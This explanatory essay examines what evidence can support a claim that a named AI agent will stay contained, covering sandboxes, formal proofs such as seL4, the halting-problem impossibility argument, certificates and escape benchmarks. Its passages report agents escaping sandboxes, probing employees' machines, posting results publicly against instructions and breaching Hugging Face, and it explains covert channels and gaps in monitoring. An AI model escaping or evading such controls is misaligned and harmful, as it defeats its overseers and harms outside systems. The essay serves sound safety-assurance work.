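# Evidence for the claim that a particular AI system can be contained

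## What a containment claim says and what would count against it

AI containment is the practice of running an AI system inside technical limits on what it can reach or change. These limits come from ordinary computer security. A sandbox restricts which files and functions a program may use. A virtual machine runs the program on a simulated computer, separate from the physical one. A network perimeter controls what traffic may leave a group of machines. Developers rely on all three when they train and test AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by repeatedly running commands and reading the results.

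Someone approving a test of an AI system has to judge a narrow claim, such as that this model, in this cluster of computers, will not reach the live internet during this run. The general claim that "AI can be contained" covers every possible system and every possible set of limits, so it is little help with that decision. Someone who believes no limits could contain a sufficiently capable AI may still accept the narrow claim for a particular model in a particular cluster, and someone who thinks containment is easy in principle may reject it because an engineer left a port open.

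A containment claim states, with a given level of confidence, that a named AI system in a named environment will not cross a specified boundary over a specified period. Claims this narrow became urgent in 2026, after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real systems outside the authorised scope of their tests, as Raftari recounts in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026). That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for what it does. Such documentation has to include containment claims.

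### A running example

In an invented example, with invented numbers throughout, a company wants to run a coding agent for 10,000 sessions in an offline cluster over four weeks. The model is checkpoint 12, a version saved at one point in training, and it learns nothing further during the run. In each session the agent gets a programming task, a command line, a compiler, a test runner and read-only access to a software package store shared by all sessions. Each session has its own sandbox inside a virtual machine, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

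The company claims that the chance of any breach in the 10,000 sessions is below 1%. A breach occurs when the system crosses the boundary. The company counts one as soon as the agent exchanges any data with a machine outside the cluster.

Developers build environments of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the same three layers (sandbox, virtual machine and perimeter). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company used its strongest models to attack the environment.

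The 1% covers the entire run, so the chance of a breach in a single session has to be far smaller. If every session had the same chance *p* of a breach, and no session affected another, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000. Keeping that below 0.01 requires *p* below about one in a million. If the agent got out once in 10,000 sessions on average, the company would have a 63% chance of at least one breach during the run.

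But the sessions share a perimeter, a make of virtual machine and a package store. Suppose there is a 0.8% chance that somebody has set up the perimeter wrongly, in a way that any agent would stumble on. That accounts for most of the 1%, so the chance from all other causes has to stay below about one in five million per session. Cutting the run to 100 sessions would not reduce the 0.8%.

### What the claim has to name

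Evidence can support or count against a containment claim only if the claim specifies the model version, the tools, the boundary, the period, the adversary and the level of confidence.

The model version is easy to name for checkpoint 12 because that checkpoint is frozen. It is much harder to name for a training run, because training changes the model. A claim about a training run covers a series of checkpoints, including some that nobody can have tested because they do not exist yet.

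A containment claim depends on the agent's tools as much as on the model. Raftari argues that assurance should cover the complete execution system, including the objective, the shared services, the monitors and the people with authority over the run. If the agent in the running example could write to the package store as well as read from it, the company would have a different system to assure, even though the model and the perimeter had not changed.

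A containment claim has to specify which boundary an agent must cross for it to count as a breach. Under the company's definition, an agent that escapes its sandbox but gets no further than the virtual machine has not committed a breach, even though it has got through a layer the company was relying on. A stricter company might count this as a breach. The claim also has to specify what the agent is trying to do. When OpenAI has its models attack its own research systems, the models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and communicate with agents they should have no contact with. A good result on one of these goals doesn't establish a good result on the others.

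The claim lapses when the four weeks end, or earlier if the system changes so much that the claim no longer describes it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an assessment that allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training. Once the system improves beyond this allowance, the developer has to write a new assessment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls such claims "constrained" because they assert safety only within stated operating limits, such as text-only inputs from internal sources and use by authorised employees.

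The adversary is the part of a containment claim that is easiest to leave out, perhaps because it feels odd to name one's own product as the attacker. The claim should hold even if the model uses all its capabilities to try to get out. It should also allow for the model getting help, including from other runs. Raftari points out that agents can use shared infrastructure to pass credentials and techniques between runs, so that runs which engineers had bounded one at a time develop a common memory. In the running example, the package store is the obvious candidate for such a channel, so the company has to show that the agents can only read from it.

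What would count against the claim also depends on how it states its confidence. Almost no outcome would count against a claim that a breach is "very unlikely", but a breach would be evidence against a claim that the probability is "below 1%". The company could argue that the breach was the one case in a hundred, but it is more likely that its figure was wrong. Thresholds can be much lower when the outcome is worse. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues treats as unacceptable a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. That threshold is for harm, whereas the one in the running example is for breaches, many of which would hurt nobody.

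### The apparatus behind the claim

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a notation that makes missing parts easier to spot. They use "sandbox" more broadly than security engineers do, for the entire experiment around a system, including its instruments and its records, and they write it as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

Their illustration is a warehouse robot on a test stand. The letters carry over to a coding agent without much strain.

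| Letter | Meaning | Warehouse robot of Singh and colleagues | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The robot's controller | Checkpoint 12, its tools and the software that runs its commands |
| E | Model of the environment | A simulated warehouse, with a real gripper and load | Programming tasks, an offline copy of the code, the package store |
| B | Boundary | A separate network segment and a guarded work cell | Sandbox, virtual machine, network perimeter |
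| C | Inputs and disturbances that testers can vary | Object placements, artificial delays | Task difficulty, session length, tasks with no solution, deliberate faults in the settings |
| M | Measurement | Timestamps of forces and commands | Logs of commands, file changes and network traffic |
| I | Intervention | A safety relay that trips on excess contact | An automatic halt, and an engineer on call who can stop the run |
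| A | Preserved evidence | Traces, controller version, gripper calibration | The logs, with the model version and settings in force at the time |
| R | Residual risk | Human contact outside the test, untried combinations of delays | Unknown flaws in the virtual machine, settings that someone changes after the last check |

Most discussion of containment is about B, but the notation is useful because it also makes A explicit. Singh and colleagues hold that a containment claim requires a record that the relevant control was active during execution. A firewall rule in a design document shows what the engineers intended in August, but the company needs a log showing that the rule was in force during session 4,312. The company also needs to keep the agent away from that log, since a system that can edit its own record can damage both the boundary and the evidence. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines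 accordingly recommend tamper-proof storage for agent transcripts, such as accounts where entries can't be edited once written, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Singh and colleagues also separate the property testers observed, P, from the conclusion the developer wants to draw, D. In the running example, P might be "no breach in the test sessions that engineers ran", and D is "less than a 1% chance of a breach in the 10,000 sessions to come". D follows from P only under certain assumptions. For example, the tests must have covered the situations that matter, the monitors must have been able to detect a breach, and the agents must behave in the real cluster as they did in the test cluster.

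Singh and colleagues work through a case in which software agents score well on tasks in a mock-up of websites and tools. This is evidence only that the agents completed the tasks with the powers they had in the mock-up. Concluding that they are safe to run on real accounts would also require evidence that the permission controls would hold there, and the case includes none. Singh and colleagues grade a claim no higher than its weakest necessary support, so they give this conclusion their lowest grade.

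### Breaches and scope violations

An agent can do harm without escaping containment. A scope violation is an act that goes beyond the agent's instructions but uses only access it was given, so it crosses no boundary. For example, the company might tell its agent to repair one function, and the agent might also delete a folder of tests that it had permission to write to.

A single episode can include both a scope violation and an attempted breach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that noticed a missing resource and, with no good reason, began to explore other live machines under the account of the employee it was working for. This was a scope violation because those machines were within its reach. The model also tried and failed to access other employees' machines, which was an attempted breach.

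The more access a developer gives an AI system, the fewer of its acts can count as breaches. If a coding agent is allowed to use the internet, nothing it does there counts as a breach merely because it used the internet. A company could truthfully report a month without a breach even if its agent had done serious damage within the access it was given. A containment claim that allows broad access is therefore easy to support and may be of very little value.

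Misconfiguration makes it harder to judge whether an agent has crossed a boundary or only used the access it had. Raftari observes that an open network route to a machine does not amount to permission to use it. Written instructions can state what is permitted, but they restrain a program only after engineers turn them into routes, permissions and enforceable rules. Suppose the company's agent exchanges data with an outside machine through a gap in the firewall. This is a breach under the company's definition, which covers data exchanged with any machine outside the cluster. Had the company defined the boundary as "whatever the firewall blocks", the claim would survive, absurdly, because the firewall did not block the connection. Raftari distinguishes boundaries that agents defeat from boundaries that somebody set up wrongly, and anyone who has to repair the cluster should do the same, but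 the containment claim fails in both cases.

### Cannot, will not, would be caught

People who call a system contained may mean that it cannot get out, that it will not try, or that somebody would catch it in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists safeguards that match these meanings. Security measures limit what a system can access or affect. Alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, makes unauthorised actions less likely, and monitoring detects problems so that people can respond.

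A single working route out refutes the claim that an AI system cannot escape, no matter who finds the route or whether the model would ever have taken it. For the same reason, a model's good behaviour does not support the claim. *Containment Verification* (2026) states this version of the claim in its purest form. It deals with properties that software can enforce at the system's boundary, whatever the AI's capability, training or strategy, and without interpreting the AI's reasoning. These properties include the absence of unauthorised network traffic, but not truthfulness.

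The claim that a model "cannot" escape also has a weaker sense, probably the more common one, in which a route may exist but this model lacks the skill to find it. That claim depends on the model, so a stronger checkpoint can make it false even if the cluster stays the same.

A single attempt to escape, even a hopeless one, refutes "will not". OpenAI reports that its previous models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying. If the perimeter in the running example had stopped such an attempt, the attempt would have refuted "will not" but not "cannot". A breach can also happen when "will not" is true. If a cluster's perimeter has a hole, an agent can get out unintentionally by mistaking a real machine for part of its exercise.

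The claim that a crossing "would be caught in time" fails if nobody notices the crossing or if the response comes too late. Whether a response is too late depends on when the timing starts and stops. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This timing starts when the monitor flags the activity, so it excludes the time the monitor took to detect it.

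Whether an alert counts as early or late depends on what the containment claim promised to prevent. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to see what its new monitoring would have done. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitor would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is early if the claim was that the agents would not harm Hugging Face, but half an hour late if the claim was that they would stay in the sandbox. A replay is also an easier test than a live run, because recorded agents cannot react to a new monitor. In a later case that Business Today reports, the monitor flagged a model within 15 minutes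 and a person began to review the alert three minutes after that, but the model had already reached the live internet.

In the later case, the response would have come after the breach as the running example defines it, because the model was already on the internet. That definition doesn't count an escape from the sandbox alone as a breach, so the replayed alert could have prevented a breach if responders had stopped the agents before they exchanged any data with an outside machine. Monitoring can help the company keep to its 1% figure only by stopping an agent between the sandbox and the perimeter. If the company wants to count catching agents after a breach, it has to make a different claim that names the harm it means to prevent and how long an agent would need to cause it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a claim of this form, the "envelope-constrained"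 claim, which counts a system as safe so long as it halts, degrades or hands over to a human once it leaves its validated limits.

The claim that a system cannot escape needs different evidence from the claim that it will not try. If an agent never tests its perimeter in ten thousand sessions, those sessions are evidence about the agent's behavior, not the perimeter's strength. OpenAI relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain then. For the same reason, evidence that a system will not try to escape gives little support to a containment claim about a training run.

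### Where the claim goes

Developers would use such claims in a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe". Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough", which makes it clearer that someone has to choose a threshold. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, treating the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing. The company's 1% claim would be one step in such an argument. The company would also have to explain why 1% is low enough, given what checkpoint 12 could do once outside. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational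 north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### How close the evidence is to the system

Evidence about containment is generic if it comes from other systems, other environments, earlier model versions or theory, and system-specific if it comes from the same model version, tools, settings and boundary that the claim covers. These are the ends of a scale, and most of the evidence a developer can present falls between them. In the running example, a theorem about computer programs in general is the most generic evidence. An incident at another company is somewhat more specific, and tests of checkpoint 11 in the same cluster are more specific still. Logs of checkpoint 12 working in that cluster, with the same tools and settings, are the most specific.

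Which tests are closest to the system in question depends on the claim. Suppose the claim is about checkpoint 12 in one cluster, and the only tests are of checkpoint 11 in that cluster and checkpoint 12 in a different one. If the claim is the strict one that the system cannot escape, the tests of checkpoint 11 are closer, because that claim is about the cluster and hardly depends on the model. If the claim is that the system will not escape, the tests of checkpoint 12 are closer, though they may still mislead if the model has different incentives to escape in the other cluster.

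A small increase in capability can be enough to invalidate evidence of containment. OpenAI's long-task model, told to post its results only to an internal channel, spent an hour looking for a way past its sandbox, found one and published the results on a public site. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. Observing them would have provided accurate evidence about how those models behaved, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the sandbox was secure, since it presumably had the same weakness all along.

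Evidence from elsewhere on the scale can weaken a containment claim more easily than it can support one. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used brand of virtual machine and the company's cluster runs that brand, the finding immediately counts against the company's claim, even if nobody has tested checkpoint 12. A year without incident at another company that uses the same brand gives very little support to the claim about checkpoint 12, because that company's agents may never have looked for a way out.

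## Proofs and impossibility arguments

Some mathematical arguments are meant to show that nobody could contain a sufficiently capable AI. If correct, they would refute the company's 1% claim without any examination of its cluster. Other arguments prove that a particular piece of software will block every forbidden action, whatever program runs on it. A theorem holds only for the mathematical objects it defines, so the hard part is usually working out whether the real cluster fits those definitions.

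### The confinement problem

The problem is much older than modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and doesn't want it to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He wanted a solution that would stop any program from leaking data, including a hostile one, even if confinement kept the program from working properly.

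A program is clearly confined if it keeps no memory from one use to the next and calls no other program. Lampson rejected this rule as impractical, because even reading a file or waiting for a turn on the processor involves the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the other programs. His weaker rule lets a confined program call other programs only if they are confined or trusted. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if the supervisor blocks every path by which data could escape.

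Some of these paths are obvious, such as a file that the owner can read later. Others use things that nobody designed to carry messages. The program could encode data in the bill it sends for its services. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program could detect the changes in speed. That channel would be noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would get the data through as long as the effect was not zero.

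Lampson proposed letting the customer set the bill and the load in advance and having the supervisor enforce them, for example by slowing the program down. He suggested that a customer who found this too expensive could limit the leak instead of stopping it. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the channels that leak data through system load seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

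A greater difficulty than cost is that showing a program is confined requires listing every channel through which it could leak information. Lampson doubted that this could be done rigorously for even a moderately complex system. He gave six examples, said they covered the range he could think of, and assumed for the sake of argument that the list was complete.

In the running example, the company has to show that agents can only read from the package store, but on Lampson's account that may not be enough. If heavy reading in one session slows the store down for the others, the sessions can signal to each other without writing anything. This would not be a breach, because no data leaves the cluster, but it would undermine the assumption that no session affects another, which the company needs for its figure of one in a million per session. Such channels probably matter less at the perimeter,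 because checkpoint 12 may have nobody outside to receive the data, whereas Lampson's program had an owner waiting for it.

### The argument from computability

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) goes much further than Lampson and argues that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The argument uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this for every program and every input.

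Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world *D* as its input and acts on the world. They assume that *R* can simulate any other program. To contain *R*, in their sense, is to stop it from acting whenever it would harm humans and to let it act otherwise. This requires a checking procedure:

Harm(*R*, *D*) = TRUE if running *R* on *D* harms humans, and FALSE if it does not.

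Suppose that somebody has written a version of Harm that is always right. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and build a new program, HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), which does two things in order. It runs *T* on *I*, and then it runs a routine that harms humans. Running *T* hurts nobody, because *T* is a pure computation with no connection to the world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if *T* finishes, and never gets as far as the harmful routine if *T* runs forever. This gives

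Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = TRUE if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

A perfect version of Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can do this, so no perfect version exists. Since a superintelligence could run any program, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The mathematics is sound but not new. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces its core to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that no general procedure can detect any interesting property of what programs do, even one as harmless as testing whether a number is prime.

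The conclusion is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions remain possible, with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in the best case. The company's claim allows for a 1% chance of failure, so it does not conflict with the theorem. The paper's definition of containment also requires the checker to let every harmless program run. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious checker that refuses any program it cannot clear. Such a checker would be safe, though it might refuse so much that the AI became useless.

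### Particular programs and physical limits

Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves make a similar point about the related problem of whether a simple machine of a given size writes as many symbols as any machine of that size can before it stops. No single algorithm can solve this problem for every size, but an algorithm could solve it for a particular size. The algorithms have to become more complex without limit as the machines grow.

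Researchers can verify programs from restricted classes, such as those that schedule trains, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not belong to such a class. CSER answers that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That may be true of some systems, but it doesn't help the company, since checkpoint 12 has a compiler and a command line and its whole job is to write and run programs. Showing that a proof of containment could exist removes an objection to the company's claim but is not evidence for it, and CSER itself warns that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice even when they are predictable in principle.

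A better reply is that a container can work without anyone predicting what the program inside it will do, whereas Harm has to make that prediction by examining the program. Lampson wrote that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. Suppose the company ran HaltHarm on a machine with no connection to anything. Nobody could say in general whether *T* would finish, but either way the harmful routine would have nothing to act on.

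The impossibility proof depends on this kind of isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues say that running *T* is harmless because a Turing machine is cut off from the external world, and that Harm would have to simulate *R* without affecting that world. Their theorem rules out a procedure that always decides correctly which programs to release, but it assumes an idealised box in which to run them first.

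This reply also has a limit, because a container restricts what gets out but does not vet it. Staff will eventually copy finished code out of the company's cluster and use it. A sandbox cannot determine whether that code is harmful, which is the sort of question Harm was supposed to decide. The reply therefore protects the company's claim that the agent will exchange no data with an outside machine, but not the larger claim that the agent's work is safe to use.

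### What the seL4 proof establishes

If a container can work without prediction, someone can try to prove that a given container works. The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undo every protection built on top. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do only what a much shorter and more abstract specification allows.

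They did this by refinement. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a more detailed one that fixed its data structures, and the C code itself. They then proved that every step the C code can take corresponds to a step that the detailed specification permits, and likewise from the detailed specification to the abstract one. If *C* is the code and *A* is the abstract specification, then for every starting state *s* and every sequence of events *as*,

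execution(*C*, *s*, *as*) ⊆ execution(*A*, *s*, *as*).

The specification allows everything an observer could see the code do. Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, verified each step of the argument.

Klein and colleagues modelled a program running on the kernel as something that may make any change to the memory it has access to. This matters for containment because the proof then covers benign, buggy and malicious programs alike, and replacing one AI model with a cleverer one does not weaken it. The proof also implies that, as long as its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and no program can subvert it by sending it malformed requests.

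Student projects and work to adapt the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification found another 144. Most were typing errors, misread specifications and similar mistakes, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

All this took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on the proof for seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Changes to the kernel then required further work. Repairing the proof after one small addition took less than a person-week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year because it disturbed assumptions throughout the kernel. An old proof does not cover a new version, so a developer who patches its virtual machines every few weeks could not easily keep such a proof up to date.

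### What the seL4 proof leaves outside

When Klein and colleagues presented their 2009 proof, their opening slide read "0 bugs", with an asterisk leading to the words "conditions apply". They had assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct.

Later work has removed some of these conditions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof that the binary code, which the processor actually runs, correctly implements the C code. On the processors the new proof supports, users no longer have to trust the compiler. The seL4 project's own list, *What the Proofs Assume*, still includes the assumptions that the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Devices that can write to memory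 directly, as many network cards do, must be absent or well behaved, since they could overwrite the kernel. The project adds that a cosmic ray could change a bit in memory, and that the proof's predictions would then no longer apply.

Correct configuration is another condition, and it matters because wrong settings often cause real failures. *seL4*, a later paper on the same kernel by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, proves that seL4 can keep information from leaking between separate partitions of one machine. When the machine starts, an initial program has complete authority over it. That program has to create the partitions, give each one only the access it should have, and then destroy itself. The proof applies from then on. If the initial program gives a partition too much access, the kernel will enforce the wrong policy.

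Murray and colleagues also got further with Lampson's list of channels than he had thought likely. To complete the proof, they had to account for every piece of stored information that one partition might learn from another, and they found channels that surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object only when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that gave up its reference might learn whether another partition still held one. They closed this channel with a rule for setting up the machine.

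The proof does not cover timing. Its model has no detailed account of how long operations take, so signals sent through shared caches or small delays remain possible, and these are similar to Lampson's signals through machine load. Murray and colleagues also describe how a storage channel could exist despite the proof. Suppose engineers adapt the kernel to a processor with extra registers, which are small stores of data inside the chip, and forget to clear them when switching partitions. The registers would leak data, but the proof might still succeed because the model does not include them.

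A proof about a model of a machine doesn't cover the parts of the machine that the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues list three ways in which published security proofs have failed: faulty logic, unrealistic assumptions, and a proved property that was weaker than people thought. Machine checking nearly eliminates faulty logic. A reviewer assessing a machine-checked proof as evidence for a containment claim should therefore spend very little time on the derivation and most of it on the assumptions and the exact wording of the theorem.

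### Proving the layer that carries out an AI's requests

seL4 knows nothing of AI agents, and most developers don't run their agents on it. *Containment Verification* applies the same technique to the agent framework, the ordinary software that receives a model's output and carries out the action it asks for. The framework has a typed action interface, which means that it accepts only actions from a fixed list, each with arguments of a fixed kind. "Read the file at this path" might be on the list. A request that is not on the list has no way of reaching the world through the framework.

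In the proof, the AI is a procedure with no contents. The verification program, Dafny, knows only that this procedure returns some action from the list, so it has to check every action the AI could possibly return. The safety policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) on the state before a step, the action the AI requests, the effect the framework produces, and the state afterwards. The theorem is that, for every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on,

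Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i*.

An action the framework refuses counts as a step with no effect. In the first part of the proof, Dafny confirms that an abstract model of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. In the second, it confirms that each step of a more concrete model matches a step of the abstract one, as in the seL4 proof.

The guarantee holds whatever the AI does, because even an AI with a perfect escape plan could only submit requests from the list. At this layer, the guarantee supports the strict claim that the system cannot cross the boundary.

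The researchers verified PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework that its developer advertises as 100 lines long. Its interface has four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace, to call only approved tools, and to take no more than a set number of steps. They tried the method on two small workflows, in four runs total. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments these models read and write) per run. The paper gives no measurement of how much the verified framework slows an agent down. The verification took far less work than the 11 person-years spent on seL4, but the software is also far smaller, and nobody yet knows how much more work a framework with dozens of kinds of action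 would take.

In one of the workflows, the agent was supposed to open only documents from an approved list, but the template for the safety policy had a field only for tool calls. In the runs where the language model writing the specification could see the framework's code, it left that field empty. Dafny then verified that every tool call in the list was approved, which was trivially true because the list was empty. The proof did not restrict which documents the agent could open. Three automatic checks of the specification's quality did not detect the problem. Someone who saw only that the proof had succeeded could easily have believed that it covered the documents.

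The theorem also assumes what *Containment Verification* calls effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. The proof does not account for faults in the layers beneath that interface, which include the runtime (the software that executes the framework's code), the sandbox, the operating-system kernel and the hardware. In April 2026 security researchers disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade and let an ordinary program gain control of the machine. An agent able to exploit such a flaw could bypass the framework. The paper therefore recommends running a verified framework inside a sandbox.

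The proof covers even the framework only partly, because the theorem is about a model of it and not the Python code that runs. The researchers generated that code automatically from the verified version and tested it with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only the permitted ones. This test is useful evidence about the installed software, but it is not a proof.

### What a proof would do for the running example

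Suppose the company puts a broker between checkpoint 12 and the cluster. The broker is a program that either carries out or refuses each of the agent's requests. It accepts requests to read or write a file in the session's workspace, to fetch a package from the store, and to run a command in the sandbox. The company proves that no sequence of requests can make the broker access a file outside the workspace or write to the package store.

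The request to run a command undermines much of this, because a running command deals with the operating system directly instead of going through the broker. *Containment Verification* acknowledges that an interface with a general-purpose command line can guarantee no more than the command line itself does. The company could replace the command line with two narrower requests, one to compile the code and one to run the tests, but running the tests still means running code that the agent wrote. Containing a coding agent therefore still depends mostly on the sandbox, the virtual machine and the perimeter, none of which the proof covers.

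The company would still need evidence of other kinds for everything in this table.

| What the proof leaves open | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent can affect anything without going through the broker | Inspection and tests of the installed cluster |
| Whether the policy forbids everything it should | Review by people who know what the agent could do with each permitted action |
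| Whether the broker in the cluster is the version in the proof | A comparison of the installed files with the verified ones |
| Flaws in the runtime, sandbox, virtual machine and operating system | Known flaws in the same products, and attempts to break them |
| Faulty hardware, or devices that write to memory directly | An inventory of the machines, and hardware tests |
| The settings of the perimeter and the package store, at start-up and afterwards | Checks of the live settings, and logs that show them in force |
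| Signals between sessions through timing or load | Measurements on the shared machines |
| Harm that the agent does within its permissions, or through the code it delivers | Review of its actions and its code |

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the proof reduces the risk. The company had put the chance that somebody has set up the perimeter wrongly at 0.8%, which the proof does not reduce. Suppose the company had also allowed 0.05% for a breach through a fault in the broker. The proof removes nearly all of that, provided that the agent has no way around the broker. But suppose the engineers admit to a 2% chance that they have overlooked a way around it, and a 10% chance that an agent would get out by that route during the run if it existed. The chance of an escape by that route is then 0.2%, about four times the risk that the proof removed. Together with the 0.8%, it uses up practically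 the whole of the 1%.

This risk existed before the proof. Because of the proof, the company had to write down its assumption that everything goes through the broker, and so had to estimate the probability that the assumption is false. The company can lower that estimate only by searching the installed cluster for ways around the broker, because another theorem about the broker would not change it.

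## Evidence from other systems, earlier models and standard tests

Before anybody searches the company's cluster for a way out, experience with other clusters gives some idea of how likely they are to find one. A developer usually has plenty of this kind of generic evidence, including certificates for the products it bought, benchmark scores, reports on earlier models, and anecdotes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* separates comparative evidence, such as benchmark results, from tests of the system and records of its operation.

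Generic evidence is mainly useful for setting a starting probability. If 8 of 20 similar clusters had a way out, the company should start by assuming a 40% chance that its own cluster has one too. Generic evidence also gives the company a list of weaknesses to check, because engineers at different companies buy the same products and make the same mistakes with them. And it can refute a general claim about a type of boundary, such as a supplier's promise that no program can get out of a virtual machine.

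None of this can establish the company's 1% claim, because an engineer may still have left a port open in this particular cluster.

### Certificates

The company may have bought a firewall or operating system that comes with a security certificate. The best-known certification scheme is Common Criteria, which Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* describes as an international standard for independent security evaluation. A laboratory examines a product against written security requirements, and a national body certifies the result. The scheme is still in use. In November 2025, ND iTC (2025), a group of companies, government agencies and test laboratories, published a new version of its supporting document for evaluating network devices.

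Vulnerability analysis is the part of an evaluation that bears most on containment. According to a guide from IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, evaluators search for possible vulnerabilities, calculate the "attack potential" that each attack would require, and run penetration tests to check whether the vulnerabilities exist. Attack potential is a score that adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment an attacker would need. The analysis has five grades. At the lowest, the product must resist attackers with basic attack potential, and at the highest, those with high potential.

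A Common Criteria certificate therefore specifies the kind of attacker a product can resist, which many containment claims don't. But the scale is based on human attackers, and AI agents may change how much time and expertise an attack takes. Suppose evaluators decided in 2023 that these attackers couldn't carry out a particular attack because it would take several experts a few months. If a model can now do the same work in a day, the product no longer resists the attackers that the certificate describes, even though the evaluators made no mistake and the product hasn't changed.

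A certificate also covers only one version of a product, in the configuration that the laboratory examined. When the vendor fixes a flaw, the certificate doesn't cover the repaired version unless the certification body extends it. The company may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate, and it should install the repaired one. If the laboratory tested the firewall with remote administration switched off and the company's engineers have switched it on, the certificate doesn't cover their firewall.

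Buyers often look first at the evaluation assurance level, a number from 1 to 7. It describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, so a product with a higher number isn't necessarily harder to break. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2022) distinguishes attack-based evaluation from specification-based evaluation. Attack-based evaluation suits a containment claim better, because an agent looking for a way out won't limit itself to attacks that the listed requirements cover.

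Certificates for the perimeter and the virtual machines do not certify the whole cluster, because they do not cover the company's own work in setting the products up. The engineers could still have connected them badly. The company should use the certificates to choose products and to lower somewhat its estimate of the chance that those products have flaws.

### Shared benchmarks

Unlike certificates, which assess products, benchmarks usually assess models, by giving many of them the same tasks. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., March 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, an open benchmark that measures how well models can break out of a common type of sandbox when it contains known weaknesses. A model released within two months of the paper's publication saturated the benchmark.

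Benchmarks with planted weaknesses test whether a model can find and use them. The company also needs to know whether its own cluster has weaknesses, which no benchmark can show. If checkpoint 12 scores high, the company can no longer argue that a hole in the sandbox wouldn't matter because the model lacks the skill to use it. A low score supports that argument only for the kinds of weakness in the benchmark, and only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's ability.

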